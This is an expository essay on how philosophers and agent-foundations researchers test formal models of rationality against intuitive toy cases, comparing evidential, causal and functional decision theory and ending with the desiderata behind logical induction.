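# Testing Formal Models of Rational Agency Against Intuitive Cases

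## What does it mean to test a model of rational agency against intuition?

A formal model of rational agency is a mathematical description of how an agent ought to form beliefs and make choices. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have built many such models. They often test a model by inventing a toy problem, which is a small, fully specified situation. They work out the model's answer, called its verdict, and compare it with their own intuitive verdict.

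One such test needs only a die. Someone rolls it one evening, sees a six, and a year later has forgotten the result. Bayesians hold that belief comes in degrees, or credences, which run from 0 to 1 and obey the laws of probability. This person's credence in "it was a six" was 1/6 before the roll and 1 just after it, and now it is 1/6 again. The standard Bayesian rule for changing one's mind, conditionalization, tells an agent who learns L to set the credence in any claim P as follows:

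new credence in P = old credence in (P and L) ÷ old credence in L

If the old credence in P was 1, the two quantities on the right are equal, and the new credence is 1 whatever L is. Under this rule, a person who is certain of something must stay certain of it, so a person who forgets it is irrational. Smith (2013) finds this plainly wrong in *Quitting Certainties*, a review of the philosopher Michael Titelbaum's book of the same name. In Smith's view, forgetting may be a failing of some sort, but it is not a failing of rationality. Titelbaum's book replaces the rule.

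In this case, a judgment about an imaginary person was enough, without any experiment, to count against a rule central to a large body of theory. How much weight such a judgment deserves depends partly on the kind of model it is supposed to test.

### Models that guide and models that predict

Models of choice combine credence with utility, which measures how much an agent desires an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. Suppose a friend offers the agent a bet on last year's roll that gains 10 units of utility if it was a six and loses 100 if it was not. At a credence of 1/6, the bet is worth (1/6 × 10) − (5/6 × 100), or about −82. Declining is worth 0, so declining is better. At a credence of 1, the bet is worth 10, so accepting is better. Conditionalization and expected utility together therefore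 require someone with no memory of the roll to risk 100 units on it.

Expected utility theory assumes that an agent's preferences meet four conditions, which Beck and Jahn (2021) set out in *Normative Models and Their Success*. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence requires that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to a lottery that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. Continuity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C.

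Real people break all four. Whether that matters depends on what the model is for. A descriptive model is meant to explain or predict what agents do, and a normative model to guide what they should do. The same equations can be used for either purpose. In a study that Beck and Jahn use as an example, Bleichrodt and colleagues asked people to rank medical treatments. Some treatments added years of life for certain, while others offered a chance of extra years and a risk of immediate death. The researchers fitted the answers with cumulative prospect theory, which they took to be the more accurate account of how people choose. From that they derived an expected-utility model of each person and used it to work out how the person should have ranked the treatments. Where the two rankings differed, they concluded that the person had made a mistake.

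A mismatch with behaviour does not refute a model used in this way, just as students' wrong sums do not refute arithmetic. Not everyone separates how people think from how they ought to think so sharply. *From Is to Ought* (2016) describes an approach on which human thinking is, in essence, what it ought to be, and anyone who accepts that will take widespread departures from a norm as evidence against the norm. But the die case does not depend on that view. The evidence against conditionalization is the further judgment that a person who forgets has not reasoned badly, rather than the familiar fact that people forget.

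### Where the blame can fall

Every model of this kind is idealized. It omits real limits, such as finite memory or computing time, or deliberately distorts them. Beck and Jahn distinguish two kinds of idealization. A normative idealization describes a standard that agents have reason to meet. Transitivity is their best candidate, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. A descriptive idealization is false of the agent, but the modeller includes it for convenience. Continuity is the clearest case, since nobody's preferences are infinitely fine-grained, but assuming they are makes the mathematics easier. Completeness is mostly a descriptive idealization too, and economists have argued about Independence since the 1950s. In *What Is the Aim of Models in Formal Epistemology?*, De Lima Rui (2022)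 follows Titelbaum in drawing a similar distinction between idealizing to simplify and idealizing as a kind of cognitive perfection.

The distinction matters when a verdict looks wrong, because a problem caused by something the modeller added for convenience reveals little about rationality. To find the source, one has to examine the model's parts. The problem may lie in any of the three elements that *Normative Modeling* (Titelbaum 2021) identifies in all modelling: a framework, an interpretation and a domain of applicability. Roughly, these are the mathematics, the rules for connecting the mathematics to the situation, and the range of situations for which the results are supposed to hold.

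In the die case, Titelbaum changed the framework by replacing the old rule with generalized conditionalization, which compares any two times. It requires that the later credence in P, given the certainties lost in between, equal the earlier credence in P, given the certainties gained. For someone who only gains certainties, this is the same as the old rule. Between the moment before the roll and a year later, the forgetful person has gained and lost nothing relevant to the die overall, so their credence should still be 1/6, which matches intuition.

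Sometimes we can resolve a conflict with intuition by changing how we interpret a model while keeping its mathematics. The probability axioms give every logical truth a credence of 1, so on the usual interpretation anyone who doubts a difficult theorem is irrational, which seems harsh. *Michael G. Titelbaum* (Wilson 2014), another review of the same book, explains how Titelbaum avoids this result without changing the calculus. On a non-standard interpretation, a logical truth about which the agent is uncertain may not be used to derive any verdict, so it cannot support a charge of irrationality. *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling* (Roussos 2021) compares a model's interpretation to the key of a map, which tells the user which marks stand for something on the ground. For instance, the use of exact real numbers for credences may not describe believers, just as the colour of a road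 on a map does not describe the road.

Smith raises a second case, against Titelbaum's own rule, which bears on where the rule applies. Memories usually fade, and as this one does, confidence in the six should slip gradually from 1 towards 1/6, which doesn't look irrational. But as soon as the person stops being certain, the relevant certainties are the same as before the roll, and generalized conditionalization requires an immediate drop to 1/6. One could reply that a supporting certainty remains, such as "I seem to remember a six", but that only postpones the drop until this certainty goes too. Smith finds it hard to believe that every small loss of confidence comes from losing a certainty. However, Titelbaum never claimed that the framework applies everywhere, and Smith allows that gradual forgetting may lie outside its range. The original die case, which involves beliefs at only a few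 points in time, would then be unaffected.

Limiting a model's scope is often a fair defence in the sciences. In an example from the philosopher Paul Teller, which Roussos reports, physicists treat water as a continuous fluid when they study waves and as a collection of particles when they study how ink spreads through it, and neither model's success refutes the other. But those physicists can explain why each model works where it does. If a theorist restricts a theory only because someone has found a counterexample, the same move could protect the theory from any counterexample. Smith rightly calls the restriction a significant limitation.

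A model can also give a wrong verdict simply because something was left out when the case was set up. Wilson notes that if a coarse model omits evidence the agent received, the agent's sensible change of mind will come out as irrational. A finer model of the same case that includes the evidence removes the problem.

### What counts as success

Beck and Jahn doubt that a normative model can support its verdicts the way an argument supports its conclusion. The argument "You ought to live healthily; that takes regular exercise; so you ought to exercise regularly" gives a person a reason to exercise, provided the claim about exercise is true, but the descriptive idealizations in models are not true. A defender may answer that they are close enough to the truth. Presumably this means close enough for the model to give correct verdicts, in which case one must know which verdicts are correct before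 one can trust the model to give them. The same problem arises if one replaces the false assumption with another to see whether the verdicts stay the same, because some will change and somebody has to judge which changes matter.

Beck and Jahn make a more modest proposal. Suppose people have good reason, independent of the model, to accept a set of verdicts, p₁ to pₙ. If the model reproduces them all from a few assumptions and also implies q, a verdict on a case about which people are unsure, then q's fit with the pattern is some reason to accept it. On this account, a student who has agreed with expected utility theory in many cases has a reason to follow it in a choice where the student has no firm view. Beck and Jahn consider this reason fairly weak, weaker than one a good argument would give. But their proposal does explain why false assumptions are harmless, since the assumptions only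 need to capture a pattern economically and can do that without being true.

If this is right, a model has authority because it agrees with verdicts that people already have good grounds for, and a student who disagreed with most of the theory's clear verdicts would have no reason to follow it in the unclear ones. Beck and Jahn mention considered judgments as one possible source of those grounds, but they do not say that intuition alone is enough. They also mention reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments about cases, as a method for establishing such verdicts. They leave open whether a well-supported pattern could ever justify rejecting a firmly held verdict, and what to do when two models fit the known verdicts equally well but give different verdicts on q. The second difficulty is serious here because rival decision theories agree about nearly every ordinary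 purchase and bet and differ mainly in strange cases, where people have few firm verdicts.

So far the tests have been verdicts on single cases, such as "someone who forgets a die roll is not irrational." Intuition also supplies desiderata, general properties that a good reasoner should have, such as "claims that exclude each other should have credences that sum to at most 1." A verdict can count against a theory, but a theory that gets one case right may still fail on others. A desideratum covers indefinitely many cases at once, and a mathematician can try to prove that a given method satisfies it, or that no method can satisfy it together with some other desideratum.

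Proofs that requirements conflict are among the most useful results of formal work, because each requirement may look harmless alone. De Lima Rui makes this point about the paradoxes of consistency. In the standard example, a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. It seems reasonable to believe anything with a credence above 0.99, to believe the conjunction of any two things one believes, and never to believe a contradiction. The credence that any particular ticket will lose is 0.999, so one believes this of each ticket, and hence believes that they will all lose. But one also believes that one of them will win, which yields a contradiction, so at least one of the three requirements must be given up. General requirements also don't take priority over intuitive verdicts about particular cases. Conditionalization, for example, looks like an excellent general requirement, but less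 so once one considers the die case.

### Why agent foundations studies toy problems

Agent foundations is a line of research that looks for exact mathematical concepts of agency, belief and choice, largely with advanced AI in mind. Soares and Fallenstein set out its best-known early programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. They worry that a system more intelligent than its designers will find plans that no test anticipated, so they don't think it is enough to test the system extensively and have "a gut-level intuition" that it will keep working. They want an exact statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve, and they think researchers can work on that before anyone knows how to build the system.

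Soares and Fallenstein take computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess because, unlike in algebra, no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to follow every line of play through the tree of possible moves and work backwards from the results. No computer could search the whole tree, but trees and backtracking became the basic concepts of computer chess, and without them it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein hope to do for general intelligence what Shannon did for chess, so they allow their agents unlimited time and memory.

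Toy problems show where existing ideals of rational agency fail. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the player who cooperated gets 0. Standard causal reasoning holds the other player's move fixed. Defecting then scores higher either way (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so each copy defects and gets 1. But the copies run the same deterministic program and must make the same move, so the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that causal reasoning "misidentifies" defection as the best strategy. A defender of causal reasoning would dispute this, saying that defection really is best and that the copies are merely unlucky in their opponents. Soares and Fallenstein also consider cases where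 the other player runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or matches the agent's move only 98% of the time. The puzzle is closely related to Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already acted on a prediction of the agent's choice.

Other toy problems in the programme start from a property we want an agent to have. In the shutdown problem, the agent should shut down when someone presses a button, and should have no incentive to cause or prevent the press. The difficulty is finding any preferences that meet these conditions.

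Some readers doubted that work on such idealized agents would transfer to real systems. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, asked reviewers to assess three of the institute's papers, one objected that practical agents will reason by rules of thumb and will not face the logical obstacles the papers address. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that if a rule of thumb approximates something that would not work, the approximation probably won't work well either. Soares described the strategy as starting from ideal reasoners and "working inwards", with logic as the simplest setting in which to study reasoners who cannot deduce everything at once. The reply is good if practical methods do approximate the ideal under study, but a rule of thumb can also succeed for other reasons. Another reviewer asked for natural test cases in which a new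 algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones do not, and Soares agreed that the lack of them was a weakness.

The comparison with chess is weaker at one point. The rules of chess define checkmate, so Shannon did not have to decide what counted as winning. Soares and Fallenstein have no such definition of a good decision, and they set out to find one. They use formal theory to avoid depending on intuition about how complicated machines will behave. But when they choose between formal theories, their closest substitute for a checkmate rule is the judgment that one answer is clearly right in a case like that of the two copies.

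## How have toy problems been used to choose between decision theories?

Decision theorists have argued about cases like the two copies since 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing the agent does now will change what is in box B.

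Two theories have dominated the debate. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. Philosophers have tried to decide between them, and later to replace both, largely by working out which act each theory selects in small cases like this one.

### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

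Both theories tell the agent to maximize expected utility, but they use different probabilities. Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, gives formulas based on the work of the philosopher David Lewis. In simple cases they come to this:

EDT value of act A = sum over all states S of P(S given A) × U(A and S)

CDT value of act A = sum over all states S of P(S) × U(A and S)

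The states are the possible situations that the act does not causally affect, here "box B is full" and "box B is empty". U(A and S) is the utility of doing A in state S, and P(S given A) is the probability of S assuming the agent does A. So under EDT the act counts as evidence about the state, and under CDT it does not.

If dollars measure utility, the EDT values are:

only box B: (0.99 × 1,000,000) + (0.01 × 0) = 990,000

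both boxes: (0.01 × 1,001,000) + (0.99 × 1,000) = 11,000

An agent who follows EDT therefore takes only box B. The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this good, since taking one box comes out ahead whenever her accuracy is above 50.05%. For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that box B is full, whatever the agent goes on to do:

only box B: p × 1,000,000

both boxes: (p × 1,001,000) + ((1 − p) × 1,000) = (p × 1,000,000) + 1,000

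Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 for every value of p, so an agent who follows CDT takes both and usually finds box B empty.

This case seems to favor EDT, and the smoking lesion is the standard case against it. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and also has a 99% chance of giving them fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% chance of getting the cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth 1,000,000. The agent cannot tell whether they have the lesion.

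Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that everyone who smokes has the lesion and nobody else does. The EDT values are:

smoke: (0.01 × 1,001,000) + (0.99 × 1,000) = 11,000

refrain: (0.99 × 1,000,000) + (0.01 × 0) = 990,000

So an agent who follows EDT gives up smoking, although this does nothing to prevent cancer. Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". Under CDT, the probability of escaping cancer is the same number p for both acts, so smoking is better by 1,000. Egan, like most people, finds it clear that the agent should smoke. (Defenders of EDT have a standard answer, the tickle defence, on which an agent who feels the craving already has the bad news, so that smoking adds none.)

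Many people think the agent should take one box and should also smoke, but neither theory allows both. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that no rational agent could consistently do both, because the two problems have the same structure. All the numbers above stay the same if "box B is full" becomes "the agent escapes cancer" and "takes both boxes" becomes "smokes". In each problem, something the agent's act cannot affect determines whether the agent gets the million, and the agent then decides whether to take a sure thousand.

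Causal decision theorists usually respond by giving up the one-box intuition. They say that leaving $1,000 behind is as pointless as refusing to smoke, and that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, answer that there must be a relevant difference between the cases, because even a follower of CDT would treat them differently in advance. Before the prediction, such an agent would sign a binding promise to take one box, since signing would cause the predictor to fill it, but would turn down a binding promise not to smoke, since signing that would not prevent cancer.

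### One rule for both answers

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to how the predictor works. To predict the agent well, she must have something like a model of how the agent decides. They compare the agent and the model to two calculators that are both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if one displays 7336, the other will too, because both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. A lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so it is merely correlated with smoking.

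Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule of choosing the best output for one's own decision procedure, wherever that procedure runs or someone models it:

FDT value of act A = sum over all outcomes O of P(O if the agent's procedure outputs A) × U(O)

In Newcomb's problem, if the procedure outputs "one box", the predictor's model very probably does too, so box B is 99% likely to be full, compared with 1% if the procedure outputs "both boxes". The expected values are again 990,000 and 11,000, so the agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion, the chance of cancer is the same whatever the procedure outputs, so the agent smokes. The same rule gives the intuitive answer in both cases.

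The prisoner's dilemma between two copies, or psychological twins, has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. These are also the four possible payoffs in Newcomb's problem. A follower of CDT therefore defects, and a follower of EDT cooperates. A follower of FDT also cooperates, reasoning that both twins run the same procedure and that both do better if it outputs "cooperate".

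This objection to CDT applies only to an agent who has to choose while the two copies are still identical. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) say that if a programmer can change one of the copies after the copying but before the game, CDT correctly implies that the programmer should make it defect. The two programs would then differ, and the other player's move really would be fixed.

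In the cases so far, FDT has agreed with one of the older theories. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, FDT disagrees with both. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift into the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent is lying. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once they reach the city, should the agent pay?

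By then the agent is safe, so paying has no good effects, and it isn't good news either. CDT and EDT both imply that the agent should keep the money. An agent who knows this about themselves cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them behind. Under FDT, the agent asks what would happen if the procedure they are running in the city output "pay" or "don't pay". If the driver misjudges 1% of agents of each kind, the values are:

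pay: (0.99 × −1,000) + (0.01 × −1,000,000) = −10,990

don't pay: (0.99 × −1,000,000) + (0.01 × 0) = −990,000

So the agent pays, which is also what many people think is right.

| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT | Common intuition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box | one box, though opinion is divided |
| Smoking lesion | refrain | smoke | smoke | smoke |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate, though opinion is divided |
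| Parfit's hitchhiker | don't pay | don't pay | pay | pay |

Only the FDT column matches the last column in every row. But the two rows marked as divided carry less weight, since causal decision theorists don't share the intuitions in them. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) accepts that Newcomb's problem is not convincing evidence for either side, and looks for cases with more "univocal" verdicts. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2023) holds that EDT is flawed, but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it, because rival theories such as FDT agree with EDT there.

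### Cases against causal decision theory

Cases like the smoking lesion converted Egan to causal decision theory, and Egan later used the same method against it. In the Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. She is a good shot with a good gun, so she thinks she would probably hit him if she shot. But she knows of a lesion that makes people likely to attempt murder and likely to lose their aim at the critical moment. Most people who shoot have it, and most of them miss. Hitting is worth 10 to Mary, missing −10 and not shooting 0.

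Suppose Mary's credence that she would hit is 0.7, but falls to 0.3 on the assumption that she shoots. CDT uses the first number, which makes shooting worth (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 10) = 4, so according to CDT she should shoot. Using the second number instead would make shooting worth −4. Egan thinks it is irrational for Mary to shoot, because she would be choosing the act she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome.

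Egan reports that some people do not share this intuition, but that nearly everyone shares it in a second case, the Psychopath Button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live among them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Under CDT, he should press it as long as he thinks he is probably not a psychopath. Egan concludes that CDT is wrong but says he has no theory to replace it.

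Defenders of CDT reply that Paul should not stop at his first calculation. Soares and Levinstein set out the version of this reply developed by the philosopher James Joyce. If pressing looks best, Paul should expect to press, which is evidence that he is a psychopath. Taking that evidence into account makes pressing look worse. He should keep adjusting his credences until they stop changing, and by then he will be confident that he won't press. On this view, Egan's verdict depends on letting Paul act on credences that ignore evidence he already has.

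This helps with Paul but works less well for Mary. In Joyce's version of the Murder Lesion, shooting is worth 10 if Mary hits and −30 if she misses. Her credences settle when she thinks it 25% likely that she has the lesion, because shooting is then worth (0.25 × −30) + (0.75 × 10) = 0, the same as not shooting. Joyce holds that she may then do either. Soares and Levinstein assume that she picks at random, with odds that match her credences. If nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion, she will shoot about a quarter of the time and nearly always miss. Her average will be about −7.5, compared with 0 if she never shot.

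Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues instead that if Newcomb's problem does not already refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. This argument has some force, since in all of these cases the act is evidence about a state that it does not affect. But in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whether box B is full or empty, whereas shooting is better for Mary only if she would hit. Somebody could therefore take both boxes because doing so is better either way, and still think that Mary should not shoot. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) also defends CDT, but grants that the act CDT recommends to Paul is "seemingly absurd".

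Soares and Levinstein think Random Coin, which they take from Ahmed, is a clearer case. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for them tomorrow. He has already chosen between Damascus and Aleppo by predicting where the agent will be, and his predictions are perfect. If the two are in different cities, the agent lives, which is worth $1,000. Someone offers to sell the agent, for $1, a truly random coin whose result not even Death can predict. Letting the coin choose the city gives a 50% chance of survival. But under CDT the agent treats Death's location as fixed, so at least one city seems to offer a 50% chance or better, worth at least $500. The coin is worth only $499 after its $1 price, so the agent turns it down, goes to the city Death predicted, and dies.

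Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse the coin. But Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says that most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT gets such cases wrong, and that he knows of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict. So it is doubtful that the people even this case is meant to persuade would all give the same verdict on it.

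### Cases against functional decision theory

FDT has at most a handful of followers among academic decision theorists, according to the critical essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). The best-known counterexample is Bomb, which the philosopher William MacAskill describes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

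Under FDT the agent takes Left. If the agent's procedure outputs "Left", then the simulation almost certainly did too, so there is almost certainly no bomb. The chance of burning is 1 in 10²⁴, while choosing Right costs $100 every time. Left therefore has the higher value unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶. But the agent can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent who knows for certain what each act will lead to should choose the act with the best result. FDT violates it, while under both CDT and EDT the agent pays the $100 and lives.

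Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, defends the verdict in a reply beneath MacAskill's critique. Demski's example is updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. Under this theory, an agent chooses a policy, which specifies what to do for each possible observation, and judges it by the probabilities before any observation. By that standard, "take Left even if there is a bomb" is an excellent policy, because it saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. Demski also argues that nobody should state a toy problem without clearly specifying how agents get into it. In Bomb, that process includes all the cases in which Left is empty, so a fair assessment has to count them.

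MacAskill objected to judging acts by the agent's earlier probabilities. Suppose someone used to think they preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. Their earlier beliefs favour avocado, yet clearly they should choose hummus. Demski replies that the best policy, even by the earlier beliefs, is to eat whichever one turns out to taste better. This reply works for the sandwich because the best policy recommends the same act as the agent's current knowledge. In Bomb the two conflict, and the reply doesn't explain why an agent who can see the bomb should still care about cases that did not happen.

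MacAskill also doubts that FDT gives the one-box answer in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor might base her prediction on nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She would then have no model of the agent's reasoning, so under FDT the link between the agent's choice and her prediction would be a mere correlation, and the agent should take both boxes. Demski suggested accepting this. But as MacAskill says, the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor predicts.

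It is also unclear when two physical systems run the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. It computes the same thing as the ordinary calculator if its makers use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, but something different if the sign has its usual meaning. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which interpretation is right. If so, there is no fact about what FDT implies either. Demski replies that the vagueness was partly deliberate, and that other theories face similar problems when the agent is a computer program that can prove things about its own actions.

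The problem comes from FDT's formula, which requires the probability of an outcome if the agent's procedure were to output something that it mathematically does not output. Schwarz notes that anything follows from a mathematical impossibility, including both that box B is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, but point out that people comfortably reason about unproved theorems. For now, whoever applies FDT to a toy problem must judge which things depend on the procedure, so some of FDT's success with the cases is due to that person's judgment. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that, given this dependence between agent and predictor, taking one box must be the answer. That may be so, but critics object that nothing in the theory establishes the dependence.

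Schwarz's own cases are more ordinary than Bomb. In one, a blackmailer threatens to reveal a ruinous secret unless the victim pays $1, once. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay. FDT implies that the victim should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because the victim is already facing blackmail and can no longer avoid it.

In another case, Procreation, someone is deciding whether to have children and knows that doing so would make them miserable. They have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and they would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT implies that they should have children. A follower of CDT in the same position would stay childless and have a much better life.

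A commenter on Schwarz's post defended FDT by arguing that these situations are impossible if the predictions are perfect, and rare if they are nearly perfect. For example, a blackmailer who never makes a mistake never blackmails an agent who would refuse. Schwarz replied that the cases assume predictors who sometimes make mistakes, and that a better test of a theory is how well its followers do across many decision problems, no matter how those problems came about. He added that he could not prove his test was better, and said the same about the original disagreement: "Neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises."

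He offers another explanation of why it can seem wise to refuse blackmailers or cooperate with a twin. An agent who follows CDT can refuse to pay if they are vengeful enough to prefer ruin to paying, and can stay silent if they care about the twin's prison sentence as much as their own. If evolution gave people such feelings because they are useful, the intuitions behind FDT may reflect what people care about rather than how they should choose.

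### Revising the theory, rejecting the intuition or denying the case

Someone whose theory gives a counterintuitive verdict can revise the theory, reject the intuition or deny that the case is well formed. People on every side of this debate have used more than one of these responses.

FDT revises CDT by changing what CDT holds fixed. *Egan and Agents* instead revises EDT by adding a test for whether EDT would mislead the agent. If it would, the agent replaces the real conditional credences with fictitious ones that are all equal. In the smoking lesion, the agent uses the same probability of cancer for smoking and for refraining, so the revised theory recommends smoking. But if the only reason to accept the test is that it picks out the cases where EDT looks bad, the revised theory will match those cases without explaining them.

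MacAskill would rather keep CDT and apply it to more than acts. Defecting against a twin can then be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because others can tell what sort of person one is. *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as Commitment* (2026) similarly suggests that FDT's odd verdicts come from something outside decision theory, akin to cooperating with one's past self. Both proposals keep the intuition but take it to be about something other than which act is right.

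The smoking lesion shows how a case can turn out to be badly formed. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue for FDT, but then call it "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If everyone in a population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The correlation can be real only if the agent unknowingly differs from the other people in the statistics and also doesn't know their own desires.

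A case called XOR Blackmail replaces the smoking lesion. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner will not pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying means there are no termites and the homeowner loses $1,000, while refusing means there are termites and the homeowner loses $1,000,000. A follower of EDT therefore pays. But paying does nothing about termites, and people who pay lose $1,000 whenever their house is sound. A follower of CDT or FDT refuses. This is a better argument against EDT than the smoking lesion because the homeowner can know their own desires perfectly.

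Cases used against FDT can also be underspecified. Another commenter on MacAskill's critique noticed that Bomb does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have chosen Left, so a real agent who sees a bomb can infer that the predictor made one of her rare mistakes and should take Right. The objection to FDT works only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

Soares and Levinstein say that the Murder Lesion is underspecified too. FDT's output is fixed by its inputs, so a lesion cannot change it, and the case must specify how the lesion and the theory together produce the act. They give one version in which 20% of people have the lesion. FDT then implies that the agent should shoot, because the value of shooting is (0.2 × −30) + (0.8 × 10) = 2, reduced only by the chance that the agent ignores the theory. They admit that agents who shoot may do worse on average,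 but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Causal decision theorists say much the same about people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and get $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares most plainly reject an intuition about a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see the $1,000,000 and the $1,000. Most people say the agent should take both boxes, as CDT and EDT imply, whereas FDT implies leaving the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, since in each the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 only if someone predicts that they will then give up $1,000. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the vivid description of the money, or a sense of owing something to the driver, explains the difference, and they conclude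 that such intuitions deserve little trust. But then the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay, which supports FDT, deserves little trust too. A defender of CDT can take both boxes and attribute the wish to pay the driver to gratitude.

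## How did a list of intuitive requirements lead to logical induction?

Decision theorists have mostly tested their theories one case at a time. Researchers who study logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about the implications of what one already knows, started instead with a list of intuitive requirements and looked for a method that met as many as possible. This search led to logical induction, a criterion for credences in mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

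### Why probability theory rules out doubt about provable facts

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows which program it runs can be unsure of its output in two ways. They may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss they did not see, and then they need an observation to find out. Or they may know the input but not have worked out the answer, for instance if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, which they could determine by thought alone.

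Probability theory has no room for doubt about the digit. If A implies B, its laws require that

P(A) ≤ P(B)

Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a mathematical truth, and every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". An agent who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, similar reasoning requires a credence of 0. Yet a credence of about 10% seems sensible for someone who has not calculated the digit, since there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour any of them.

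The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950. Later writers suggested that an agent need not respect an implication until someone has proved it, but this permits a credence of 90% as well as one of 10%. Titelbaum's reinterpretation of the probability calculus allows people to doubt difficult theorems, but it also does not specify how much they should doubt them.

### The list

According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a major obstacle was that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Researchers therefore listed desirable properties and studied how they fit together and where they conflict. Their paper collects seventeen of these properties, many of which others had proposed decades earlier.

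| Desideratum | What it requires, or an example |
|---|---|
| Computability | A computer can carry out the method |
| Coherence in the limit | With unlimited time, the reasoner's credences would obey all the laws of probability |
| Approximate coherence | If a program cannot output both 0 and 1, the credences in the two outputs sum to at most 1, even before anyone runs it |
| Statistical patterns | If nobody can predict a late digit of pi, the credence that it is a 7 is about 10% |
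| Calibration | Of the claims in which the reasoner has a credence of 30%, about 30% are true |
| Non-dogmatism | The reasoner is not certain of a claim without a proof |
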